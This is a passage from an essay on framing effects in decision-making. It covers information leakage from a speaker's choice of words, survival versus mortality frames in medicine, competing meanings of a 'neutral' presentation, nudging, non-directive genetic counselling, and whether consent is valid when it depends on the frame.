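The results of another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments can be used to calculate how much a listener can learn from a speaker's choice of description. Participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had one with five black sides and one white. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those with one black side reported how often the die came up black, compared with 36% of those with five black sides. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

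Now imagine a listener who can't see the die and thinks the two kinds equally likely. If the dice are fair, three of each colour is equally probable with either one, so the result by itself reveals nothing about which die it was. Suppose the speaker says "black came up three times out of six". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the die has only one black side is

0.5 × 0.83 / (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.36) ≈ 0.70.

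If the speaker instead says "white came up three times out of six," the same calculation with 17% and 64% gives about 0.21. The two reports are true in the same circumstances, but the listener should believe quite different things after hearing each one.

A listener who has to bet on which die it was will be right half the time if they treat the two reports alike, as description invariance requires. A listener who bets on the die with one black side after hearing "black", and on the die with five after hearing "white", will be right 73.5% of the time (the average of 83% and 64%).

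The frame in this example is informative only because the two rates, 83% and 36%, differ. If speakers reported black equally often with both dice, the listener's probability would stay at 0.5 whatever they said.

### Unspoken recommendations

A speaker's wording can also reflect an opinion. Sher and McKenzie described a research team to participants as either brilliant or hopeless, but gave the same success rate in both cases. Participants then had to report the team's record to a manager as either successes or failures. They were much more likely to mention successes when the team had been described as brilliant. In an earlier experiment by Duchon and colleagues, people playing supervisors gave a team more money when its record was described as 30 successes in 50 projects than when it was described as 20 failures in 50. If people usually describe good teams by their successes, the larger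 budget was a sensible response to the report.

Gigerenzer's *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?* applies this reasoning to medicine. A patient considering heart surgery needs to compare the chance of survival with and without it. "After five years, 90% are alive" gives only one side of that comparison, so the patient guesses the other from the doctor's choice of words. In experiments with hypothetical scenarios, 80% to 94% of participants used the survival frame when the alternative to surgery was worse, and fewer did when the alternative was better. Gigerenzer concludes that a survival frame works as an unspoken recommendation. He suggests that a doctor might prefer to hint for fear of a lawsuit if explicit advice goes wrong, or because the advice rests on a gut feeling.

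The strength of the hint depends on how often doctors use the survival frame when surgery is the worse option. Suppose 90% of doctors talk about survival when surgery is better and 80% do when it is worse. A patient who starts out thinking surgery is as likely to be better as worse should become about 53% confident that it is better after hearing the survival frame, but only 33% confident after hearing the mortality frame. So if doctors usually talk about survival out of habit or to comfort frightened people, a patient should take "10% die" as quite a strong warning but "90% survive" as barely a recommendation.

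None of this shows that inferences cause framing effects. Two experiments by Leong and colleagues in 2017, which McKenzie and colleagues describe, provide more direct evidence. In the first, people valued a basketball player more highly if he "made 40% of his shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group, given the same frames, gave lower estimates of a typical player's performance after reading "made". A third group read a description that included both percentages, along with one estimate from the second group. Their ratings showed a similar gap depending on which frame the estimate came from, so the inference was enough to produce the effect without the frame.

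In the other experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect. They already knew what a typical player scores, so they had less need to guess. The same people showed the usual effect when the subject was a medical treatment, so they weren't harder to influence in general.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast the leakage explanation with an older one, that words like "lean" and "made" have pleasant associations. Associations alone can't explain why "half empty" changes beliefs about what used to be in a glass. But the expertise result doesn't rule them out, since someone who knows exactly how good 40% is may be harder to influence by any means. Both processes could affect the same listener. The leakage experiments also justify only the direction of a response, not its size. A patient who hears "survive" may be right to think slightly better of a treatment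 but still raise their opinion of it far too much.

#### The disease problem

Leakage explains choices between a sure and a risky option less well. In the disease problem, the researcher puts both programmes in the same frame, so we would need to know why a speaker who describes both in terms of lives saved is recommending the sure one in particular. The lung cancer question raises the same difficulty for Gigerenzer's account, because respondents had figures for both treatments and didn't need to guess at a missing comparison.

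Sher and McKenzie tested whether a speaker's wording hints at which programme they prefer. They gave participants full descriptions of both programmes, asked which one they preferred, and then had them describe the options to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the framing of the sure programme did reveal something about the speaker's preference. But both groups tended to describe the gamble using both "saved" and "die", unlike the original problem, and Sher and McKenzie call the evidence too sparse to settle the matter.

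### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

In 2014, David Mandel challenged the disease problem on the grounds that its two sure programmes are the same only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that many. If 300 of the 600 people live, "at least 200 people will be saved" is true but "at least 400 people will die" is false, so on this reading the descriptions are not equivalence frames. It would also make sense to choose the sure programme when it is described by lives saved and the gamble when it is described by deaths. The gamble saves 200 people on average, so a programme that saves at least 200 does as well or better, and one in which at least 400 die does as well or worse.

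Mandel asked 147 people how they had understood the numbers. Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* reports that when the problem gave only one side of an outcome, 64% chose the "at least" reading and 30% chose the exact one. But when a different story attributed the choice to scarce medical resources, most people took the number saved as an upper limit.

Adding the word "exactly" should remove the effect if Mandel is right. With the original wording, 58% of his participants chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. Each group had only about 38 people, too few to show whether "exactly" had removed the effect or done nothing.

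In *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, blogging as Joe and Leif, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong effect even with the word "exactly" added. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Over two years, 63% of his students chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die, a gap of 38 points.

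Chick, Reyna and Corbin also failed to confirm Mandel's result in 2016, as Fisher notes, and they questioned his direct evidence. People who are asked what "200" meant just after choosing the sure programme may pick whichever meaning makes their choice look reasonable. Yeo accepts that this could have inflated the 64%. McKenzie and colleagues add that gain and loss wording also affects choices between sums of money, where people are unlikely to read an amount as "at least" that amount.

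Some people probably do read the numbers as "at least" that many, as Mandel suggests, but this reading can't account for most of the effect in the disease problem. Kühberger found in 1995 that the framing effect disappeared when the sure option stated that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. This seems to support Mandel, because the wording rules out the "at least" reading. But the wording also states both sides of the outcome, which could remove the effect for other reasons.

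The issue matters more for surgical survival and mortality rates than the size of the disputed effect suggests. Yeo points out that the two medical frames leave unequal room for misunderstanding if patients read the numbers as minimums. "At least 90 in 100 survive" allows 0 to 10 deaths, while "at least 10 in 100 die" allows 10 to 100. A patient who thought every number in the range equally likely would expect an average of 5 deaths under the survival frame and 55 under the mortality frame. Few patients can be that mistaken, but even a milder version of the error would make the operation sound more dangerous under the mortality frame.

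Geurts made a related objection in 2011 that doesn't depend on anyone misreading the descriptions. He argued that if two phrases mean the same thing, we should be able to swap them inside a longer sentence without changing whether it is true. But someone can call it good that 200 people will be saved without calling it good that 400 will die, so the phrases differ in meaning. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this helps, because a difference in meaning gives a chooser a new reason only if it comes with a difference in relevant information, and there is none in Geurts's example.

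### When listeners stop trusting the frame

If people respond to wording because they draw inferences from it, they should respond less when a speaker has no reason to be helpful. Leong and McKenzie tested this in *Friend or Foe?* with 73 pairs of students. One student in each pair, the speaker, chose how to frame a proportion, and the other used the frame to guess whether the reference point was high or low. For the first 16 rounds, both scored a point when the guess was right. For the next 16, the speaker scored only when the guess was wrong.

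While the students were cooperating, speakers chose frames according to the reference point and listeners drew the matching inferences. Once they were competing, speakers stopped choosing consistently and listeners' inferences no longer differed between frames. Unlike a patient making a single decision, listeners played repeated rounds with feedback, so they may have learned during the game that the frames had become useless, instead of distrusting them from the start.

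Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people in total. Making the speaker and listener compete instead of cooperate consistently reduced the framing effect. In other conditions, making the speaker seem less free to choose a frame reduced the effect only some of the time, mainly when the same people saw both frames. This should have worked at least as well as competition, because a frame that the speaker didn't choose can't reveal the speaker's opinion.

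People are sensitive to leaked information, but they discount the words of an opponent more readily than those of someone who is constrained in what they can say. An opponent's motives are familiar from everyday life, whereas noticing a constraint requires asking what the speaker would otherwise have said. Ghasemi and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that framing effects come entirely from careful inference, since a careful reasoner would discount both speakers' words.

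### Framing effects without leaked information

Even if a listener learns nothing from the frame and takes every number as exact, switching options when the frame changes is a mistake only if one option is better for that person. McKenzie and colleagues argue that often neither is, because people's values are not precise enough to rank every pair of options.

In the lung cancer figures, for example, 10 more patients in 100 die during treatment with surgery than with radiation, but 12 fewer are dead after five years. Imagine a patient who would accept one extra point of immediate risk in return for a cut of somewhere between 1 and 1.5 points in the five-year risk, and whose values are no more exact than that. To be worth it, surgery would have to cut the five-year risk by somewhere between 10 and 15 points. It cuts it by 12, so this patient's values don't favour either treatment. If the patient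 picks surgery after reading about survival and radiation after reading about deaths, neither choice conflicts with those values.

This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer either option if it were improved even slightly. Our patient would still have no preference if surgery saved 12.1 points instead of 12. Standard expected utility theory excludes such cases by assuming that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. McKenzie and colleagues see no good argument that rationality requires complete preferences.

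The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a bolder claim, that some framing effects are a sign of rationality. He focuses on people whose values conflict. A standard example is the student in an essay by Sartre who is torn between leaving the country to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. Leaving looks right when he sees the choice as a question of duty to society, but staying looks right when he sees it as a question of duty to a parent. Bermúdez argues that a rational person in this position should be able to consider the choice in each frame and compare the considerations each one highlights. Someone who does so may well feel drawn in different directions by different descriptions of the same act.

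The person in Bermúdez's account has considered both frames, but participants in most framing experiments saw only one, and many would have responded to the other just as readily. Moving between two views and weighing them takes skill, but adopting whichever one a speaker offers does not obviously require any. Bermúdez applies his account to self-control, fairness and cooperation and, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, does not use it to explain simple cases like the disease problem. His examples also tend to involve descriptions of different features of a situation, whereas "90% survive" and "10% die" describe the same one.

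Imprecise or conflicting values don't justify every inconsistency either. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of money problems, each popular choice may have been acceptable alone, but choosing both was a mistake by anyone's values, because it left people $10 worse off than the rejected options would have, whatever happened. McKenzie and colleagues concede this but doubt that such matched pairs are common outside the laboratory.

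#### What people think of their own answers

Kahneman later proposed letting the choosers decide, after seeing both versions, whether the versions differ enough to justify different choices. He and Tversky did not report how many of the people who contradicted themselves wished they hadn't. In 1993, Frisch asked people who had contradicted themselves on the disease problem whether its two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% thought they should, and in another 47% did.

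McKenzie and colleagues have since asked people about a doctor who could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or leaving 20% sick. Just over half thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of wording. Reading arguments for description invariance, for information leakage or for both made no significant difference to their answers. In a second experiment, 45% of participants rated beef as leaner or fattier depending on the label. After seeing the labels side by side, only 15% changed a rating.

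These answers undermine the claim that everyone who shows a framing effect regrets it. They are less convincing as evidence that the effects are reasonable, because people who have just given two different answers have a motive to defend them, an objection Chick and colleagues raised against Mandel. In the beef experiment, people who had rated the two labels differently judged doing so about three points more reasonable, on an 11-point scale, than those who hadn't. McKenzie and colleagues also mention a 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck that took a different approach and got rather different results.

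### What happens when a rule fixes the frame

Information leakage depends on the speaker being free to choose a frame, and a default-frame rule removes that freedom. In the dice example, suppose a rule requires every speaker to report how often black came up. The probability of hearing "black" is then 100% with either die, so a listener who knows the rule still gives each die a 50% chance. Because the wording no longer hints at a recommendation, a speaker who wants to make one has to state it.

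A listener who doesn't know the rule will still reason from the way people usually talk. On hearing "black", this listener will be 70% sure that the die has only one black side, but will be right only half the time. A listener who thinks there is an even chance that such a rule exists will be about 57% sure. An inference that is sensible in ordinary conversation leads to error here, although the speaker has said nothing false and implied nothing on purpose.

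This error would be larger if the rule required the less usual wording, because people who don't know about the rule would read more into it. Mary's listeners learned little from "half full", the usual way to describe a glass, and a good deal from "half empty". Similarly, if surgeons normally talk about survival and a hospital orders them to talk about deaths, patients who haven't heard of the order may think an ordinary operation is unusually dangerous. This impression should fade as people get used to the new wording, but a patient who has only one operation in their life may never get used to it.

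A hospital that always reports deaths could announce that rule, but there is some reason to doubt that this would be enough. In Ghasemi and colleagues' experiments, telling listeners that a speaker had little choice weakened the framing effect only sometimes. The announcement also would not stop readers from taking "10 in 100" to mean "at least 10 in 100", because that reading comes from the number and not from the speaker's freedom. The hospital would still need to write "exactly 10 in 100" or otherwise make clear that the figure is not a minimum.

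## What a neutral presentation could be

For some patients, a hospital has no neutral way to state the risk of an operation, even if it doesn't want to influence them.

1. Anyone who states a fact has to use some description of it.
2. Some listeners would choose differently under different equivalent descriptions.
3. A presentation is neutral for a listener only if no equivalent presentation would have changed that listener's choice.

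Therefore, no presentation is neutral for those listeners. The first premise is hard to deny and experiments support the second, so anyone who wants to reject the conclusion has to question the meaning of "neutral" in the third.

### The argument in symbols

*(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) provides a notation for choices that depend on framing. Let *A* be the set of options and *F* the set of possible frames. Then *c*(*A*, *f*) is the option a person picks from *A* when they see frame *f*. If a patient accepts surgery when told the survival rate but not when told the mortality rate, *c*(*A*, survival) is surgery and *c*(*A*, mortality) is no surgery.

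By the third premise, a frame *f* is neutral for a person only if *c*(*A*, *f*) = *c*(*A*, *g*) for every other frame *g* in *F*. If one frame meets this condition, every frame in *F* leads to the same choice, so they all meet it. If any two frames lead the person to different choices, no frame in *F* meets the condition, so none is neutral for that person.

Salant and Rubinstein also define the set of options that a person would choose under at least one frame:

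{*x* : *c*(*A*, *f*) = *x* for some *f* in *F*}.

A neutral frame can exist only if this set has exactly one member. Adding a new frame to *F* can enlarge the set but never shrink it, so no new presentation can make a frame-dependent listener consistent. Neutrality in this sense depends on the listener. "10% die" is neutral for a patient who would refuse the operation however the surgeon described it, but not for one who refuses after hearing "10% die" and would have accepted after hearing "90% survive".

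The proof assumes we know which presentations belong in *F*. Salant and Rubinstein define a frame as information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, and they warn against treating relevant information as a frame. For example, a matchmaker should choose different men for different women, so the woman being matched isn't a frame. Wording that reveals a surgeon's opinion of an operation is also relevant information.

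Somebody therefore has to decide which differences are irrelevant. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, finds no widely accepted criterion for deciding this. Kahneman and Tversky suggested showing people both versions together, but that doesn't settle whether the experimenter or the chooser has to recognise them as equivalent, or under what conditions. A hospital can't test whether a leaflet is neutral in this sense until it has decided what patients may reasonably care about.

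### Six meanings of "neutral"

People also call a presentation neutral for reasons that have nothing to do with whether a different one would have changed the choice.

| Meaning | A presentation is neutral if |
|---|---|
| Invariance | no equivalent presentation would have changed the listener's choice |
| Even treatment | it gives both outcomes the same prominence |
| No intent to steer | the speaker didn't choose it to push the listener towards an option |
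| Accuracy | no equivalent presentation would leave the listener with fewer factual errors |
| Settled preference | it leads the listener to the option they would want on reflection |
| Custom | it uses the wording people normally use |

The impossibility argument rules out only invariance. To compare the six, imagine 100 patients considering the same operation. Sixty would accept it whether they read "90% survive" or "10% die", 20 would refuse it either way, and 20 would accept it only if they read "90% survive". So 80 patients would accept after reading a survival leaflet, and 60 would accept after reading a mortality leaflet.

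**Invariance.** Both leaflets are neutral for the 80 patients who would choose the same way with either one, but neither is neutral for the other 20. Equal acceptance rates wouldn't prove that two leaflets were neutral for everyone. Each might lead 70 patients to accept, even if ten of the 20 would accept only with the first leaflet and the other ten only with the second.

**Even treatment.** Neither leaflet treats the two outcomes evenly, since each names one and leaves the reader to work out the other. Removing emotive words doesn't fix this. The benchmark's "neutral" questions, for example, still gave only the chance of success. Giving both rates comes closer, although one still has to come first. The hospital could instead toss a coin to choose each patient's leaflet, which would treat the outcomes evenly across the group and lead to 70 acceptances on average. But each patient would still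 read only one frame, and for 20 of them the coin would decide whether they had surgery.

A presentation could be called neutral if the speaker has **no intent to steer** the choice. Two surgeons meet this condition if, out of habit, one talks about survival and the other about deaths. If each saw the same 100 patients, 80 would accept surgery after hearing about survival and 60 after hearing about deaths. The lack of intent may matter when we judge the surgeons, but the wording still changes the decisions of 20 patients.

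Whether one leaflet is more accurate depends on why the 20 patients change their minds. If they read "10% die" as "at least 10% die", the survival leaflet gives them a more accurate picture, though adding "exactly" to the mortality leaflet might do just as well. But suppose all 100 patients understand that exactly 10 in 100 die, and the leaflets still lead to 80 and 60 acceptances. The leaflets are then equally accurate.

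**Settled preference.** Suppose that, after careful thought, 12 of the 20 would want the operation and eight wouldn't, while the other 80 patients already choose what they would want. The survival leaflet then leads 92 patients to the right choice for them, and the mortality leaflet leads 88. Neither leaflet leads every patient to the right choice, and the hospital would somehow have to find out what each of the 20 would want.

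A patient may also have no settled preference that a leaflet could reveal. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, ask what a patient really prefers if the wording decides whether they accept a procedure, and suggest that people often have no firm preference until someone presents the options.

**Custom.** A hospital can follow custom by finding out what surgeons usually say. 80 patients accept if surgeons usually talk about survival, and 60 if they usually talk about deaths. Patients are less likely to look for a hidden message in familiar wording, but familiarity can also hide the fact that someone chose it. Sunstein and Thaler point out that no law of nature sets a worker's retirement saving at zero until the worker signs up, even if that arrangement seems like having no policy.

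Some of these conditions are easy to meet together, as when surgeons who keep speaking as they always have satisfy both custom and the lack of intent to steer. But if the usual wording misleads people, accuracy requires surgeons to give it up. Settled preference can also conflict with even treatment. If all 20 of the patients in the example would want surgery on reflection, the survival leaflet would lead every patient to the right choice, but it mentions only one outcome. A hospital that picked the leaflet because it leads to the right choice would also be trying to steer those 20 patients. Two people can therefore agree about what a leaflet contains and how patients respond to it, but disagree about whether it is neutral.

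### Whether a pie chart is neutral

A pie chart can show that 90% of patients survive and 10% die without stating either outcome first. Some evidence suggests that this reduces framing effects. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2010), in *How to Reduce the Effect of Framing on Messages About Health*, told national samples of 492 Americans and 495 Germans either the chance of surviving surgery or the chance of dying from it. Pie charts and bar charts almost completely removed the effect of the wording on how risky people thought the surgery was. Icon arrays, which show each patient as a small symbol, reduced it less. The study measured perceived risk, not whether people would accept the surgery.

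Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed* (2015), objects that a pie chart is just another frame. Two patients might both refuse an operation after reading "10% die" but agree to it after seeing the chart. If only one of them really wants the operation, the chart has misled the other. The colours might matter too, since a patient drawn to red might agree when survival is red and death is blue but refuse when the colours are swapped. Chwang sees no reason to call either colour scheme neutral.

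In the 100-patient example, suppose that 72 people accept after seeing the chart, and that the patients whose choice didn't depend on the leaflet's wording make the same choice after the chart. Of the 20 whose choice did depend on the wording, 12 then accept, as they would have after the survival leaflet, and eight refuse, as they would have after the mortality leaflet. The total of 72 doesn't show that the chart led those 20 people to the choices they would want on reflection, even though it may look like a fair compromise between 60 and 80.

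Gamliel and Kreiner (2013), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, tested something close to Chwang's point about colour. They asked 141 students in Israel whether they would recommend a driving instructor. Some read that 85% of the instructor's students passed first time or that 15% failed. Others saw a pie chart with either the passes or the failures in red and the rest in faint outline. The positive version raised ratings by 1.08 standard deviations in words and 0.94 with charts, and the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. The sentence beside the chart also changed from "pass" to "fail", so colour may not have been the only cause.

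Overall, the students were more willing to recommend the instructor after seeing a chart than after reading the figures in words. A chart can therefore shift opinion as well as reduce the gap between two wordings. The lengths of its axes may also matter. Gamliel and Kreiner describe a study by Sun and colleagues in which people used a graph to compare two music players, one more reliable and the other more capable. Participants rated a player higher when the axis for its stronger feature was longer.

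Gamliel and Kreiner suggest that the earlier health study got good results because people saw the same chart with either wording. In another of their own experiments, where the text always mentioned both outcomes, adding a chart of only one outcome reduced the framing effect, and adding a chart of both removed it. This suggests that including a chart of both outcomes in a leaflet can stop the order of the words from mattering. But it doesn't show that people would have given the same answers with different colours or no chart.

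The best argument for charts is probably that they help people understand the numbers, though this depends on the reader. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* reports that some people struggle to read graphs, and that results are mixed on whether graphs make people overestimate small probabilities more or less.

In *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, Leland, Schneider and Wilcox define a "transparent frame" for choices involving risk or time, prove that it is unique, and give a procedure for constructing it. A writer who followed the procedure would have little room to favour one option. A unique frame doesn't guarantee invariance, though, because someone could still choose one option under it and a different option under an ordinary frame. The theory predicts such shifts, and an experiment confirmed most of its predictions for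 risky choices.

Chwang proposes helping patients reach the same decision under every frame, rather than looking for a special frame. A doctor could explain the framing effect, or ask patients to write down the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, which eliminated the effect in one study he cites. This changes how patients respond, which is the only way to get the same decision under every frame once the set of frames is fixed.

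Chwang considers the possibility that a patient told to think like a scientist might accept an operation under every frame, while the same patient told to think like an insurance agent might refuse it under every frame. The patient would be consistent each time, but the exercise would have decided the outcome, as the wording did before. Chwang replies that there is no evidence that this happens, and that a doctor could explain this influence too. He accepts that nobody can remove every framing effect and asks doctors to deal only with the most important ones, just as informed consent requires them to disclose only the most important facts. A hospital could similarly check whether patients choose the same way under a few frames, such as survival, mortality and a chart.

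### From unavoidable influence to permitted influence

If every presentation has some influence, it may seem sensible to choose the one with the best influence. Sunstein and Thaler make this argument with a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever food comes first. The director could arrange the food to make customers better off, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would have chosen anyway. The last is hard if their choices depend on the arrangement. Sunstein and Thaler define paternalism as trying to influence people's choices for their own good, and they call opposition to it "a literal nonstarter" because the food has to go in some order. Sunstein (2024) still maintains that people can't avoid some choice architecture, the design of the settings in which they choose.

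Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, separate several claims that tend to be conflated in this argument. The claim that every setting influences people is true but trivial. It doesn't make paternalism inevitable, because the director could arrange the food to maximise profit or leave the order to chance.

Critics also see a moral difference between influence that someone chose for its effect and influence that nobody planned. *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen, 2022) quotes Hausman and Welch, who argue that deliberate shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another" even if people would have chosen just as badly without it.

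A ballot paper illustrates the gap in the argument from inevitability. Some candidate has to come first, and Salant and Rubinstein mention that the order of candidates may influence voters. This doesn't entitle an election official to put a favourite at the top. The official can draw lots, and even if that were impossible, having to choose some order wouldn't justify choosing one because it helps a favourite. A hospital likewise has to use some wording, so we can't blame it merely for using wording that influences patients. But to justify printing the survival leaflet because it leads more people to accept surgery, the hospital would also have to show that more of them should accept, and that it may act on that judgment.

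But leaving things as they are doesn't avoid responsibility as easily as the critics suggest. Ivanković and Moles imagine Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who can reliably predict what customers will choose under every layout, including the existing one. Whatever she does, she picks a layout knowing its likely effect. Bill, another manager, knows the effect of only one layout, so he can avoid controlling his customers' choices by not using it. Ivanković and Moles conclude that it makes little moral difference whether someone in Carolyn's position rearranges the food or leaves it alone.

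A hospital that has tested both leaflets on large groups is like Carolyn. It knows that one leads to 80 acceptances and the other to 60, so it can't excuse its choice by saying that it only kept the old leaflet. Many individual surgeons are more like Bill, because a surgeon who has never seen such figures may have little idea how a particular wording will affect patients. Even researchers have wrongly predicted which way a frame would push them. Testing leaflets therefore makes it harder for a hospital to claim neutrality on the grounds that it didn't mean to influence anyone.

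Ivanković and Moles go further and suggest, less convincingly, that reliable prediction also reduces the moral difference between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. One hospital might switch to the mortality leaflet because patients understand it better, while another might switch in order to perform fewer operations and save money. Both foresee that acceptance will fall from 80 to 60, but only the first would have reason to look for an equally clear leaflet that didn't have this effect.

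Pedersen defends intentionally shaping other people's choices by arguing that designers inevitably contribute to those choices and may therefore consider what they will be. Even if this is right, it doesn't settle which leaflet a hospital should use. Ivanković and Moles say their own argument has the same limit. They deny that an arrangement is better merely because nobody designed it, but leave open which arrangement is best.

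### Non-directive counselling

Genetic counsellors have tried to make neutrality a professional rule. In what the psychologist Carl Rogers called non-directive counselling, patients define the problem and their own goals, and the counsellor helps them work towards those goals (*Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*). In genetics, this generally means giving people all the relevant information without advising them what to do. *Balancing obligations* (Xafis, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2015) mentions several reasons for the rule, including respect for patients' autonomy, disagreement about abortion, and the need to avoid any suggestion of eugenics. These are strong reasons not to steer people, and counsellors can't easily justify steering them by pointing to an outcome everyone agrees is good.

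Genetic counsellors who try not to steer their clients still have to state the odds. Suppose two parents both carry a recessive condition, so each child has a 1 in 4 chance of having it and a 3 in 4 chance of not having it. If the couple would ask for a prenatal test after hearing one figure but not the other, a counsellor who gives only one figure affects the decision without offering an opinion. *Framing, truth telling and the problem with non-directive counselling* (Kirklin, 2007) argues that understanding framing can reveal where non-directive counselling inadvertently fails to meet its own ethical aims.

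Kirklin's concern goes beyond the choice between equivalent descriptions. Chwang reports that Kirklin also worries that giving a prognosis already assumes that life is better than death. Similarly, a counsellor who mentions the odds of a genetic condition may suggest that the condition is something to avoid, whichever of the two figures the couple hears. Treating the two outcomes equally can't remove that suggestion, because it comes from the choice to discuss them at all.

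Counsellors mean different things by "non-directive", which is part of the difficulty. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* reports definitions from 31 Polish clinical geneticists. Of these, 21 mentioned full and true information, 21 mentioned having no impact on the patient's decision, and 17 mentioned enabling patients to decide independently. Most gave more than one of these. A counsellor can give full and true information in either frame, but can't avoid having an impact on a frame-dependent couple. Some of the geneticists, however, explained that by having no impact they meant not imposing an opinion or not ordering a particular action. Counsellors can do that, because it depends on their own conduct and not on how the couple responds.

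Clinicians and patients may still disagree about whether the clinician made a recommendation. Xafis and colleagues describe a study of counselling about whether to resuscitate extremely premature babies, in which 67.7% of mothers thought the counsellor had recommended a treatment, but only 27% of counsellors thought they had. The mothers may have heard a recommendation in how the counsellors presented the facts, or they may have misremembered the conversation. The study doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but it does show that counsellors who believe they made no recommendation can't assume the patient heard none.

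Some doubt that non-directiveness is achievable. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* cites the unequal relationship between counsellor and client as one reason, and reports that midwives and obstetricians have found themselves becoming more directive, partly because patients asked them to. But offering less guidance isn't a good solution. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* warns that giving patients a mass of information and then becoming passive can make them feel abandoned. Xafis and colleagues describe parents whose babies had died in intensive care and who felt that staff had left them to decide about treatment alone. These parents later struggled with whether their decision had been morally acceptable.

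Xafis and colleagues therefore prefer "balanced" information, which gives each option the weight that the evidence and the ethical reasons justify. They compare this with public debate, where strict neutrality would mean giving astrologers as much weight as astrophysicists on the movement of the planets. Balance can justify an open recommendation when one option is clearly better. But it doesn't help a counsellor choose between "1 in 4 will have the condition" and "3 in 4 will not", because the evidence for both statements is the same. If the counsellor has a reason to favour testing, saying so at least lets the couple question it, which they can't do with an influence they haven't noticed.

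## Whether a choice that depends on the frame is the listener's own

A patient might accept an operation only because the surgeon said "90% survive" instead of "10% die". Anyone who proposes a rule about wording needs to explain what, if anything, goes wrong in such a case. Medical ethicists have worked on this question the most, usually by asking whether the patient has really consented.

Chwang calls consent valid when it can make an operation permissible. A patient who agrees under threat hasn't given valid consent, and most bioethicists think the same of one who agrees because nobody mentioned the main risks. In the earlier example, 20 patients in 100 would accept surgery after reading the survival leaflet but refuse it after reading the mortality leaflet. It is less clear whether these 20 give valid consent if they read the survival leaflet and sign.

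### A patient who would say both yes and no

In 2011 the philosopher Jason Hanna argued that if a patient would agree to an operation after reading "90% survive" but refuse after reading "10% die", their consent is irrelevant to whether the surgeon may go ahead. Agreeing after reading the first description suggests that the patient has waived their right to be left alone, because that description covers what matters about the operation. But the second is equally informative, so the fact that they would refuse after reading it suggests that they have kept the right, and there is no reason to favor either description.

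More information won't resolve the contradiction, because the patient already has all of it. Hanna thinks framing effects are common and unavoidable, and therefore suggests, more tentatively, that consent may not have the power people usually think it has to waive rights.

Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, denies that consent is invalid merely because the person would choose differently under an equivalent frame. Hanna accepts that consent is insufficiently informed if the person would refuse under a more informative description. Such a refusal matters because it reveals a missing fact, whereas a patient whose choice changes between "90% survive" and "10% die" isn't missing any fact about the operation.

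Gelinas also questions whether both frames are adequate for obtaining consent. If negative wording leads to poorer understanding, and the surgeon knows this, the mortality frame may not be adequate by itself. The cumulative death figures in the lung cancer experiment may have had this problem, because many readers mistakenly added them up. A refusal based on that mistake would be a weak reason to doubt the consent the same patient gave after reading about survival.

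Director (2024), in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, argues that consent can depend on something trivial. People agree to sex because of how someone smells, and to plans with friends because they are in a good mood. If a waiter mentions only the salad special and the customer orders it, the waiter should bring the salad, even if the customer would have ordered steak had the waiter mentioned that instead.

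The waiter example is a weak match for framing because a customer who hears about the steak learns that there is steak, whereas a patient who has understood "90% survive" learns nothing new about the odds from "10% die". The good mood example is a closer match, and it does suggest that everyday consent can still be valid when it is influenced by something that gives a person no reason to agree.

Director finds a narrower principle more plausible, that consent is invalid if it depends on something that ought not to matter to the decision. Director still rejects it, arguing that it would let others treat an inconsistent adult without regard to their consent. This doesn't follow, because if a patient's "yes" is invalid, the surgeon has no permission and must ask again or leave the patient alone. The worry applies better to Hanna, who, as Director reads the argument, would have doctors use frames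 to steer patients towards the medically better option.

### Framing for the patient's benefit

One can support the same kind of steering and still consider consent important. Cohen (2013), in *Nudging and Informed Consent*, defends many uses of nudging, which means influencing people's choices predictably without removing any options. Cohen concedes that a nudge can improperly exploit a patient's cognitive weaknesses, but follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in holding that informed consent exists to protect patients from coercion and deception. The statement "90% survive" is accurate and contains no threat, so on this view a doctor who uses it to lead a patient to a beneficial treatment can help the patient while respecting their consent.

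Critics reply that consent can be invalid even without coercion or deception. Blumenthal-Barby (2013), in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, imagines one doctor who offers a patient $100,000 to choose a particular treatment and another who yells until the patient gives in. Neither deceives the patient, though the one who yells is arguably coercing them. In Chwang's clearer example, someone who takes advantage of a drunk person's agreeableness hasn't obtained valid consent, even without a lie or a threat. These cases show that coercion and deception aren't the only things that can invalidate consent, but they don't show that framing can.

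Cohen also argues that the preference a patient expresses is their actual one, even if a frame produced it, while the refusal they would have given under another frame is only hypothetical. Chwang points out that an ignorant patient's consent is also actual, but few people think that makes it valid.

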